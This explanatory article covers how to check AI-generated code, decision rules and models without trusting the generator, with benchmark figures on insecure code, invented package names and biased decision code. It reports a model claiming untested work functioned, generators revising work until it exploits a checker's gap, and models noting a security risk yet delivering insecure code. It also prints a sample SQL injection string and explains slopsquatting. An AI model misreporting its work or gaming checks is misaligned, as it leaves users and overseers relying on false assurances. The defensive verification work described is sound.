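# Checking AI-generated code, rules and models without trusting the model that produced them

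## What it means to check an artifact without trusting its generator

AI models write computer programs, decision rules and small predictive models, which then run without the AI model that made them. A payroll office may use a script to compute wages long after the conversation that produced it. Whoever depends on the script needs some way to tell whether it is right. Reading it over is a weak check because, as Cook writes in *Automation and Validation*, the output of these models is "plausible by construction". Cook adds that a system that does correct work 90% of the time could still be very valuable to anyone who can identify the other 10%. Most methods for identifying the incorrect work are older than language models.

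### Terms and an example

An *artifact* here means code, a rule set or a predictive model that an AI model produced and that runs without that AI model. The AI model is the *generator*. A *checker* is the program, person or procedure that accepts or rejects the artifact.

Suppose a town pays a benefit to poorer households. A household qualifies if its monthly income is at most 1,200 plus 400 for each member after the first. An official asks an AI model for a program that applies this rule. The program works out the limit correctly and then uses "less than" where the rule has "at most". For a household of n members with income x, the two versions are:

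- the rule: x ≤ 1,200 + 400(n − 1)
- the artifact: x < 1,200 + 400(n − 1)

For three people the limit is 2,000. A family of three with an income of exactly 2,000 is entitled to the benefit, but the program rejects it. The two versions agree at every other income, so if the town records income in whole units, the program is wrong at one income for each household size. The flaw is small, but real families can have an income exactly at the limit.

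A *specification* is a precise statement of what the artifact must and must not do. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) splits it into a precondition, which the input has to satisfy, and a postcondition, which relates the output to the input. For the benefit, the precondition could be that n is a whole number of at least 1 and x is not negative. The postcondition is that the answer is "qualifies" exactly when x ≤ 1,200 + 400(n − 1). A household of zero members fails the precondition, so the specification places no requirement on the answer.

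An *oracle* is a source of correct answers that a checker compares outputs against. It might be a caseworker who knows the rule, a file of past decisions or an older program. Testing depends on an oracle because, as McConnell and colleagues point out, a tester can use only inputs whose right answer is already known by other means.

The last element is the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be right for a check to mean what it seems to mean. If the caseworker's list of answers wrongly shows the three-person family at 2,000 as refused, the faulty program matches the list and passes. Proofs have a trusted base too. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write proofs and which checks every step. Lecture notes from MIT name its kernel as the only component that must be trusted and call everything else, including code from language models, "untrusted search". That fairly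 describes what must be trusted for a proof to be valid, but whoever wrote the proved statement must also have written the one that was wanted. If the proved program has to run on a real machine, the trusted base also includes the compiler and the processor.

To check an artifact without trusting its generator is to keep the generator, and everything it wrote, out of the trusted base.

### Why the generator's own tests are not evidence

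A generator usually delivers the artifact with comments, a set of tests and a note that all the tests pass. Suppose the model misread the benefit rule. It will write the comparison with "less than", add a comment that households below the limit qualify, and write a test that expects a refusal for a family of three at the limit of 2,000. The test passes because the code and the test, like the comment, come from the same misreading. Tests with incomes of 1,500 and 2,500 would also miss the error, since the correct and misread rules give the same answers for both.

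A model sometimes claims that its output works without having tested it. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 4.8 to build and validate a demonstration. The model wrote in the accompanying documentation that the demonstration worked, but simple cases gave wrong output. When challenged, the model replied that it had written the claim without running the demonstration.

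Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, more systematically studied tests that models write for their own code. One task was a checkout function with two conflicting rules: orders of $50 or more ship free, and adding an item must never lower the total. A $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, so adding an item that brings the subtotal to $50.00 lowers the total by $4.98. Three language models noticed the conflict, and each resolved it differently. Each wrote between 134 and 745 tests, and its program passed all of them but broke a rule in the request. Across ten such coding tasks, the same thing happened every time. A reviewer who accepted every program that passed its own tests would have missed all 33 violations.

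The score of 33 out of 33 partly reflects the set-up. Shashank planted a contradiction in every request, so every program had to break some rule, and because all the test suites passed, the reviewer was bound to miss every violation. The score therefore does not estimate how often generated code goes wrong in ordinary work, but it does show that hundreds of tests can pass without revealing a choice the requester never made. Shashank's study of hardware designs is better evidence for the general point. In that study, language models wrote assertions, which are formal statements of how a circuit must behave, and independent proof engines checked faulty circuits against them. The engines worked correctly, but the process still certified 56 of 244 violated requirements (23%) because the assertions did not capture them.

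Checking the artifact with another model helps less than one might hope, because models tend to make mistakes in the same places (correlated failure). In nine of ten coding tasks that each contained a planted conflict, all three models tested resolved the conflict the same way.

The generator's extra output can still be useful, but only to the extent that an outsider can confirm it. Anyone can rerun a failing test or try a counterexample, which is an input on which the program goes wrong. A bare report of success isn't evidence because it contains nothing an outsider can check.

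### Honest mistakes and intent to mislead

How strict a check has to be depends on what one assumes about the generator. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest from malicious proof attempts. An honest attempt aims at a valid proof and may contain mistakes and bugs, but no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. A malicious attempt is designed to trick the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The manual counts "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" as malicious. It then sets out increasingly strict checks, from looking at the editor to rebuilding the proof in isolation.

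This rule is a precaution, not a finding about what AI models intend, and there is good reason for it even if they intend nothing. A generator that keeps revising its work until the checker accepts it will sooner or later try something that happens to exploit a gap in the checker. If the gap is easier to reach than a correct artifact, the revisions are likely to end up there.

An honest author's errors don't depend on which cases the checker chooses, so a sample of cases drawn in advance is informative. An artifact built to mislead may be right on exactly the cases its maker expects and wrong elsewhere, so the checker has to keep its cases secret. It also has to protect its own materials, as McConnell and colleagues illustrate with sorting. The checker must confirm that the items in the sorted list are in order and compare them with the original input, because the program may have dropped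 or replaced some. It therefore needs a private copy of the input or some way to prevent changes to it.

If an answer comes with a proof that anyone can verify, and the proof holds, the answer is correct no matter who produced it or why.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Checking is useful because it often takes far less work and skill than doing the job again. Matrix multiplication is an example. Let A and B be square matrices, which are tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. The school method for multiplying them takes about n³ multiplications, and faster methods are more complicated. Suppose an untrusted program receives A and B and returns a matrix C that is supposed to equal AB.

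In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick test of that claim. The checker picks a column r of n entries, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. It computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr, which it computes separately. If they differ, C is certainly wrong. If they agree, C has passed one round. The checker only multiplies matrices by columns, and each of the three products takes about n² multiplications.

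A two-by-two case shows what can happen. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). The true product has rows (4, 10) and (10, 20). The untrusted program returns (4, 10) and (10, 21), with one entry wrong. The checker could draw any of four columns:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | error missed |
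| (0, 1) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | error caught |

Half of the draws expose the error. The University of Washington's *Lecture 13* shows that the chance of a miss never exceeds one half, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say d in row i and column j. The test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including entry i. That entry is d times r_j plus a sum that does not involve r_j. Since d is not zero, once all the other coin tosses are fixed, exactly one value of r_j makes this entry zero. The coin gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and at most one of these is that value, so the chance of a miss is at most 1/2.

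Each round uses fresh tosses, so the rounds are independent. The probability that a wrong C passes k rounds is at most 1/2^k (Chandra and Michael, 2019), which for ten rounds is 1/1,024. With n = 1,000, ten rounds take about 30 million multiplications, while the school method takes a billion. How likely a passing C is to be right also depends on how often the program errs.

The proof does not depend on how C was produced, so its bound on the chance that a wrong C passes holds whether the program is careless or hostile. The checker must choose r at random after C is fixed, because a program given r in advance could easily build a wrong C with the right value of Cr. Anyone relying on the check then needs to trust only the checker's own copies of A and B, a source of random bits, exact arithmetic, and a few lines of code that multiply a matrix by a column.

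### From checked results to checked programs

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned such tests into a general theory, known as result checking, in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (journal version 1995). UC Davis' *Lecture 10* defines a checker by two conditions. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must declare it correct, whatever input is being checked. If the program is wrong on the input being checked, the checker must declare it buggy with overwhelming probability. If the program is right on that input but wrong on some other, the checker may give either verdict. The checker may also run the program on further inputs of its own choosing. Running a program twice is not a check in this sense, because a second run may expose a transient hardware fault but will repeat a fault in the program.

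McConnell and colleagues make checking easier by having the program do more. A certifying algorithm returns a witness with each answer, an extra output that proves this particular answer correct and is easy to verify. The idea took hold in LEDA, a library of algorithms. Its test for planar graphs (networks that one can draw on paper without crossing lines) had declared some planar graphs non-planar because of a coding mistake, although the underlying algorithm was known to be correct. The repaired version returns either a layout for the drawing or a part of the graph that rules one out. It is 900 lines long, and its checkers total 130 lines. Another LEDA program, which finds the largest possible pairing of points in a network, has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. Short checkers matter because people can write them correctly and even prove them correct. *Certifying Software Verification*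 (Beyer, 2025) applies the approach to software verification, where the tools that analyse programs produce witnesses of their own.

A witness shows that one answer is correct, but an artifact will also be used on inputs nobody has examined. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) attaches a proof to the program instead. The party that will run the code publishes a safety policy, and the untrusted producer sends the code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient derives from the code itself a logical formula that, if provable, guarantees the code obeys the policy, then checks that the proof establishes that formula. If someone tampers with the code or the proof, the check usually fails, and when it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. The recipient has to trust the policy and a simple validator, but not the producer.

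The policy determines what such a proof covers. In Necula's main example, a hand-written routine adds up the integers in a list, and the policy requires it to read only permitted memory and to return an integer. A routine that returned zero for every list would also satisfy that policy.

The benefit program could likewise be memory-safe and still refuse the family at 2,000. There is also no shortcut like Freivalds' test for checking its answers. Each answer is either yes or no, so if a checker could judge an answer faster than one can compute it, trying both on the checker would be a faster way to compute it. The computation is trivial anyway, and the difficulty is to establish that the program follows the rule for every household before anyone relies on it.

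Testing runs the program on households the generator has not seen and compares its decisions with an oracle. This exposes the flaw only if one of those households has an income exactly at its limit. Formal proof covers every permitted household at once, and a sound proof checker will reject any proof of the faulty program as long as the specification uses "at most". Regeneration produces a second version of the program from the same rule by another route and compares the two versions' decisions. This exposes the flaw if the comparison includes a household at its limit and the second version does not have the same flaw.

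## How often generated code is wrong or insecure

People who measure faults in AI-generated code mostly look for security flaws, because these have a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and scanners for them already exist. No comparable tool can detect that software for calculating benefits applies a rule about household income incorrectly. The evidence on security flaws is therefore much better than the evidence on ordinary mistakes.

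### Why working code can be insecure

Suppose the town's official also asks for a page on which a caseworker types a surname and sees the matching households. The records sit in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. The generated program builds each command by joining pieces of text:

`"SELECT * FROM households WHERE surname = '" + name + "'"`

For the surname Smith, the database receives a command ending in `surname = 'Smith'` and returns the Smiths. Now someone types `x' OR '1'='1` into the box. The database receives:

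`SELECT * FROM households WHERE surname = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The apostrophe after the x closes the name, so the rest of the typed text becomes part of the command. Since '1' always equals '1', the condition holds for every record, and the page lists every household in town. This attack is called SQL injection. The usual remedy is a prepared statement, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever the person typed only as a name.

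A functional test enters a surname and checks the resulting list. The two versions of the program return the same lists for Smith, Jones and a surname nobody has. O'Brien would break the unsafe version because its apostrophe leaves a malformed command, so a tester who happened to try it might notice the problem. But the official asked only for a page that finds households, and someone writing tests from that request would have no reason to include hostile input. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, an early report by the security company Veracode, likewise points out that a developer can ask for a query without saying how to build it, which leaves the choice to the model.

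### Veracode's scans

By July 2026 Veracode had tested more than 100 models in four rounds. Each model gets 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four kinds of flaw. Each task is a single function with some code missing and a comment describing what that code should do. The prompt never mentions security. The four flaws are SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting, in which a web page displays a visitor's text without neutralising any script it carries, and log injection, in which a visitor's text enters a log file unfiltered and can forge entries. Veracode checks whether the result is secure with its own scanner, which analyses the code without running it.

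Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% for the 11 newest models, which scored between 50% and 68%. This means about 44% of tasks produced code with a known vulnerability. Nearly all of the code compiled. Pass rates in earlier rounds were also within a few points of 55%.

In October Veracode (2026) announced its first meaningful gain, an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%, and the announcement compares this with a previous high of 68%. But Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year before, so the best score has risen by one point since then. The average also covers a different set of models, 18 instead of 11, as Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out. Some of the gain may come from new models joining the list. Vonk gives these pass rates by kind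 of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

The table doesn't match the headline figures. Vonk noticed that the October column averages 50.4%, against 62% overall. The July column averages 49%, against 56% overall, though the two should match because each kind of flaw had 20 tasks. The table probably pools every model since the series began, while the headline figures cover only the newest. If so, 18 new models could barely change the averages of a pool of more than 100, and the three-point rise for cross-site scripting would hide a much larger rise among the new models.

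Veracode attributes the low scores on log injection and cross-site scripting to an architectural limitation of the models. A model can learn the general rule that prepared statements are safer than joined strings, but preventing log injection depends on whether a variable holds text from a visitor, which can't be determined from a single function. The test can't establish that the limitation is architectural, because the models weren't given the rest of the program. A human programmer given the same fragment would also have to guess, or clean every variable to be safe.

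Veracode did not check whether the generated code worked, so a function that never ran its query would count as secure. Its staff reviewed a small sample by hand and found such cases extremely rare. Veracode also sells the products that its press release for the July report, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), recommends as the answer. The release states that the models were tested without the tools and human reviewers that a software team might add.

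### Tests on whole projects

Much generated code now comes from agents, which read a project, edit several files and run the result. In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, tested four recent models on this kind of work. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists them as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8. They solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose. Checkmarx, which sells security tools, initiated and paid for the study. According to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, Kabanov's organisation kept full control of the design and conclusions.

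Kabanov reran two published benchmarks: CyberSecEval, which uses short snippets, and SusVibes, which has 200 tasks set in real projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025) built SusVibes from the histories of 108 open-source projects. For each task, they found a change that repaired a security flaw, went back to the version before the repair, removed the whole affected feature and wrote a request for it. An agent then has to write the feature again. The project's existing tests show whether the feature works, and the tests added with the repair show whether the old flaw has returned.

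When Zhao and colleagues first ran the benchmark, their best combination of agent and model produced working code for 61% of the tasks and secure code for 10.5%. In March 2026, on *Agent Security League*, a leaderboard based on SusVibes and run by the vendor Endor Labs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced working code for 84.9% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.2%. Kabanov's figures for later models show a clear improvement in security, although the set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison.

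*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the most recent and most demanding of these benchmarks, makes three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities: fill in a function, write a file, and rebuild a larger part of the project. Its security tests replay an attack against the running program. Six agents completed between 73.6% and 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced working, secure code for 25.1% of the tasks, and did so at all three sizes for only 12% of the vulnerabilities.

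Wu and colleagues work at the National University of Singapore and at Alibaba. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max was used to help write the benchmark and was also tested on it, where it ranked in the middle. Many of the inherited tests examined the program's text, so an agent could sometimes pass by adding the right comments. Five security experts rewrote the functional and security tests, and accepted them only if the vulnerable program passed the functional tests and failed the security test, and the repaired program passed both.

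The *BaxBench* benchmark (2025) asks models to write complete server programs. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. None of the 11 models in its original trial regularly produced code that was both correct and secure. *SecureVibe* (September 2026) reported that training aimed at security raised models' scores on both BaxBench and SusVibes. On SusVibes, the trained models had a smaller gap than GPT 5.6 Sol, a more powerful model, between how often their code worked and how often it was also secure. So the gap depends at least partly on what developers train their models to do.

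Lack of security knowledge explains little of the insecure code. Kabanov found cases in which a model described the exact defence in its planning notes and then left it out of the code. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), agents identified the risk and still delivered insecure code in 90 of 434 runs (20.7%), often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. In Kabanov's tests, telling the model to follow good security practice raised the share of secure, working answers by 1 to 8 percentage points. Making it analyse possible attacks before writing raised the share to 43–49%. A security review afterwards raised it to 47–56% but used four to five times as much computation.

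Whether generated code is secure depends partly on chance. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* also describes three identical runs for each of 560 combinations of vulnerability and set-up. In 123 of these combinations (22%), some runs were secure and others were not. A secure program from one run is therefore weak evidence that the next program from the same generator will be secure.

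In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on 89 scenarios chosen for their security risks, and about 40% of the generated programs were vulnerable. In 2024, Georgetown University researchers used a different detector, which searches a program's possible executions for bugs. It flagged about 48% of the snippets from five models and passed 30%. The trade site AppSec Santa (2026) gave six newer models everyday requests, such as login forms and file uploads, and checked every scanner finding by hand. About one sample in four had a confirmed vulnerability. That is lower than most benchmark rates, but the study was small and used different models, so we can't tell whether the requests or the models made the difference.

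### Vulnerabilities in published software

For its *Vibe Security Radar*, Georgia Tech's SSLab traces known vulnerabilities back to the tool that wrote the code. After scanning 46,831 security advisories, the lab lists 78 published vulnerabilities from May 2025 to 24 March 2026 in which AI-generated code introduced the flaw. It names an AI model, GPT-5.4, as the verifier for the most recent entries and warns that the results may contain errors or omissions.

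The Georgia Tech lab's count of 78 includes only cases in which the AI tool left a trace. OpenClaw, a project that its developers seem to have written largely with AI, has more than 300 advisories, and the lab could confirm about 20. Hanqing Zhao of the lab estimates that the true total is five to ten times the count. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026) gives a slightly earlier count of 74 out of 43,849 advisories, or 0.17%, but Zhao told The Register not to read it as a ratio. Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4% of public commits (recorded changes) on GitHub, so the ratio would imply that AI code is far safer than human code, which he did not find credible.

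InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that new cases of such vulnerabilities rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. More AI-written code or better tracing of vulnerabilities to AI would produce such a rise even if each line were as safe as before.

Scans of public code can measure how often AI-generated files contain weaknesses, but only among files that carry a trace of AI use. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 GitHub files whose developers had credited an AI tool and found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. Developers who credit the tool may differ from those who don't, and *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes that repository histories often fail to record AI use at all. It also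 reports that GitHub Copilot introduced a command-injection risk into a project called hysteria2, and that developers later removed the risk in a change Copilot also helped to write.

### Errors that have nothing to do with attackers

The functional scores above are the closest measure of how often agents make ordinary mistakes. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, agents failed the hidden functional tests on 8.7% to 26.4% of the tasks. The true share of faulty programs is probably higher, because each task has only about 11 functional tests on average, and so few tests could miss a boundary error like the one in the benefit program.

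Boundary errors can be serious. One vulnerability on Georgia Tech's list was in an OpenClaw plugin that could restrict access to users on an allowlist. If the allowlist was empty, the plugin let in everyone who could reach it. A test with two permitted users and one stranger would have passed.

Silent failure handling is harder to notice. Suppose the benefit program fetches incomes from a tax office's server, and the generator added a line that returns zero whenever the request fails. While the server is down, every household seems to have no income and so qualifies. The program shows no error, and every test run while the server is up still passes.

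Mismatched units cause similar errors. Suppose the server supplies weekly incomes but the program compares them with monthly limits. A family of three with 500 a week earns about 2,167 a month, which is over its limit of 2,000, but the program compares 500 with 2,000 and grants the benefit.

A scanner can recognise a query built by joining strings in almost any program. But without knowing the rule the code should follow, it can't tell whether returning zero is a mistake or whether the number 500 is in the wrong unit. This is the main reason there are few good estimates of how often such mistakes occur. Researchers have begun to classify these problems, and *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) provides a taxonomy based on repository histories, AI conversations and interviews with developers. Some errors, such as calls to software packages that don't exist, are specific to language models.

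### What the rates cannot tell

Nearly every benchmark task allows a particular flaw, so the 38% failure rate in Veracode's October round is the chance of a flaw where one is possible. If one function in ten allows such a flaw, the rate over all functions is 3.8%. But a single flaw can make an application insecure. If flaws were independent, an application with ten places where one is possible would have a less than 1% chance (0.62¹⁰) of having none. In practice, a model that joins strings unsafely in one place will tend to do so in the next, so flawless applications are more common than this and many of the others have several flaws.

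Scanners miss some flaws and flag some sound code, so the rates they report can be too low or too high. If p is the true share of flawed files, s the share of those that the scanner catches and f the share of sound files that it wrongly flags, the scanner reports a rate of ps + (1 − p)f. For example, if 5% of files are flawed, a scanner that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of sound files reports 4% + 9.5% = 13.5%, and about seven in ten of its alarms are false. These numbers are made up, but the result is close to the 12.1% from public GitHub files, and nobody can tell from that figure alone how many of the reported flaws are real. Checking the alarms by hand, as AppSec Santa did, removes the false ones but doesn't find what the scanner missed.

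Wu and colleagues attack the running program, and a successful attack is much stronger evidence of a flaw than Veracode provides. But each test looks only for the flaw behind one known vulnerability, so a program rated "secure" may have others. The benchmark may therefore understate how often the code generated for its tasks is insecure. The choice of tasks pushes the rate up, however, because Wu and colleagues deliberately picked difficult vulnerabilities that required large repairs in large projects.

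These results don't show that people would do better. Every SusVibes task comes from a feature that human programmers had once written insecurely, so the original human attempts all score zero by construction. Direct comparisons of human and AI-written code count only scanner alarms or review comments. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) applied one scanner to both and found the widest security gap in Java. The scanner flagged 1,948 cases of leftover debugging code, which is often harmless, in the human code and 17,533, about nine times as many, in one model's. CodeRabbit, which sells code review, found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-generated code as in human code, according to *VibeGuard* (2026).

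## Errors and biases that artifacts inherit from the generator

A language model writes code piece by piece, choosing among continuations that its training made likely. Those likelihoods stay the same until the developer changes the model, so a faulty line that training made likely can appear in the code of everyone who asks for something similar. For example, a model that tends to misinterpret a benefit rule can give a faulty program to every town that asks for one, whereas a programmer who misinterprets the rule gives a faulty program to only one town.

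A flaw that appears in 20% of a generator's programs can arise in two ways. Every request may have a 20% chance of producing it, so a second attempt will probably be clean. Or a fifth of requests may produce it every time and the rest never do, so trying again is useless. Studies of invented package names and of social bias both found something between these two cases.

Learned habits, social bias, sensitivity to irrelevant wording and deliberate poisoning can all leave flaws in readable code, where a checker can look for them. The generator's traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them, but only into a model trained on that data, so an ordinary script can't pick them up this way.

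### Learned habits and invented packages

When a model builds an SQL query by joining strings, it probably learned the pattern from public code, much of which builds queries that way. Whatever the source, if one artifact contains this flaw, it makes sense to search everything else from the same generator for it.

Most programs rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that an install command downloads by name from a public registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). Models sometimes name packages that don't exist, an error that researchers have measured especially well. Normally the install command then fails and the programmer notices. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can collect the names that models invent and publish malicious packages under them. The command then installs the attacker's code. This attack is known as slopsquatting.

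For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Install commands appeared in only about 7% of the output, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. Of the 2.23 million package references, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist, under 205,474 different names. Commercial models got 5.2% of their references wrong in this way, and open models 21.7%.

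They then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Names that always come back are the most useful to an attacker, and rerunning the request will not expose them. Random sampling alone does not explain invented names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a test in which smaller open models invented 24.7% of package names at ordinary settings and still invented 19.3% when they always chose the most likely continuation.

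Newer models invent package names less often than most of the 2024 group. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Within six months, real packages existed under 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%), and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

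A user who mentions a package that doesn't exist can lead a model to treat it as real. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with a fictitious package for loading settings. Of 17 models, 16 went along with it, and one even added a security tip. The model that invented things least often in the study described another fictitious package, meant to make user-supplied web content safe, and attributed it to Microsoft.

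The obvious check is to look each name up in the registry, but as Spracklen and colleagues warn, an attacker may already have registered it. The checker should instead compare every dependency with a fixed list that someone approved before the generator started work. This takes a few steps:

1. Collect the names from install commands, import statements and dependency files.
2. Translate module names into package names, because they can differ. For example, Python code that imports `yaml` needs a package called PyYAML. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list of shared inventions because the models had correctly imported real packages.
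3. Reject anything that isn't on the list until a person has examined it.
4. Install only the listed versions, and compare each file's cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) with the approved one. Include the packages that those packages need.

If there is no approved list of packages, dates can help. Churilov compared when a model named a package with when the package first appeared. A package that first appeared after the code requiring it was written is a warning sign. Asking the generator whether its packages are real is a much weaker check. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested this way distinguished their own invented names from real ones with over 75% accuracy, which still leaves many errors.

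### Social bias in decision code

Code that makes decisions about people can encode prejudice in an ordinary conditional statement, such as one that deducts points from anyone over 50. Researchers usually call a program f biased if changing one protected attribute, with everything else the same, changes its output. Formally, this means f(u, a) ≠ f(u, b) for some u, where a and b are two values of the protected attribute and u stands for the other attributes.

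*Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of the problem. It asked early code models to complete functions that select people by ethnicity or another trait, with names such as "find disgusting people". A classifier judged 82.6% of the completions from Codex, the model then behind GitHub Copilot, to be biased. Such functions are hard to complete without prejudice, so we can infer little from the figure about ordinary requests.

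*Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a more realistic set of 334 requests about income, employment and health insurance. With GPT-4-turbo, 52.1% of the requests produced a program whose decisions depended on age. Over five runs, 84.1% of the requests did so at least once and 18.3% did so every time. If every request had the same 52.1% chance, these figures would have been about 97.5% and 3.8%, so some requests must trigger the bias much more reliably than others.

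*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent test with 343 tasks, including 51 on social benefits with inputs such as income and household size. Between 28.3% and 60.6% of the programs that ran were biased, depending on the model. The four models were old, however, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the worst. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Chen, Tang and Storer, 2026) tested the somewhat newer GPT-4o. On credit records, 62% of its programs were biased by sex when it was told to use every attribute, and 21% when it could choose the attributes. On census records, where the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, 78% of its programs were biased by sex and none by race. Perhaps the model's training had taught it to avoid race in particular.

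Telling a model to be fair is unreliable. When Rabbi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to think step by step and ensure fairness, the share of its programs that were biased rose from 60.6% to 72.7%. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning before writing code cut the average bias rate of small open models from 64% to 40%, though an automated score for code quality also fell, from 0.72 to 0.59. The two results are hard to compare because Sun and colleagues didn't mention fairness in their prompts and looked for biased conditions in the text of the programs, while Rabbi and colleagues ran the programs.

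These rates also depend on what counts as a protected attribute. Huang and colleagues count education and occupation as protected, though an employer may have good reason to consider them. For GPT-4-turbo, they found that education affected decisions in 32.6% of programs and race in 2.1%. The specification determines whether an attribute may affect the decision. The benefit rule depends only on income and household size, so any effect of age or sex is an error.

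### A paired-attribute test with numbers

Suppose the town's records also include the applicant's age, and the generator adds a line that lowers the income limit by 200 for applicants under 25. Age was not part of the request. Perhaps the training data included many examples in which young people were assumed to have help from their parents. The program otherwise follows the rule, including when income is exactly at the limit.

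The tester takes households of one, two, three and four people, whose limits are 1,200, 1,600, 2,000 and 2,400. For each size the tester tries three incomes: 300 below the limit, 100 below it and 100 above it. That makes 12 households. The tester then runs the program on each household with the applicant's age set to 22, 40 and 70. These are the decisions for a family of three:

| Monthly income | Age 22 | Age 40 | Age 70 |
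|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | qualifies | qualifies | qualifies |
| 1,900 | refused | qualifies | qualifies |
| 2,100 | refused | refused | refused |

Three ages give three pairs per household (22 and 40, 22 and 70, 40 and 70), so there are 36 comparisons. The decisions differ in eight of them, two for each household size, all at the income 100 below the limit. The rule doesn't mention age, so one difference would be enough to reject the program.

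The test compares the program's answers with each other, so it doesn't need an oracle, but it also can't detect an error that affects everyone equally. For example, the faulty program that refuses every family exactly at its limit would pass.

Tests with ages of 30, 40 and 70 would have missed the flaw, as would tests with incomes far from the limit. Huang and colleagues address this by taking test values from the conditions in the generated code and in other programs written for similar requests. If the code compares age with 25, the tester should try 24, 25 and 26. It also helps to vary the other attributes, because a program may treat only young single applicants differently.

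Running the pairs on real records shows how many people a bias would affect, but it can make a serious flaw look minor. If only 40 of 1,000 households have incomes in the band where the extra line matters, changing the applicant's age would alter 4% of decisions. Chen and colleagues count a program as biased only if the figure exceeds 10%, a threshold they chose to avoid penalising isolated cases. The program would pass by that standard, although it refuses every young applicant in the band.

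A program can also discriminate without using the protected attribute. If it gives lower limits to certain postcodes, it may disadvantage an ethnic group even though changing the applicant's recorded ethnicity has no effect. The tester should therefore vary every other input that the rule doesn't mention. Better still, the town can withhold these inputs from the program.

### Code quality that depends on irrelevant wording

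Requests for code often mention who the program is for. This sometimes affects how secure the code is, though it shouldn't. The best-known evidence is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model that a Chinese company released in January 2025.

CrowdStrike, a security company, wrote 50 coding tasks and added phrases about the customer or its location to the model's instructions. It ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, making 30,250 requests. A second language model rated the security of the answers. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

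Without any added phrase, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were, a rise of 8.2 percentage points and a relative increase of 43%. The Tibet figure is uncertain because each variation had only 250 answers. If the baseline also had 250, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 16 points. Among 121 variations, a few would show a difference this large by chance. The stronger evidence is that CrowdStrike found significant increases for several related subjects that are politically sensitive in China, including the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong.

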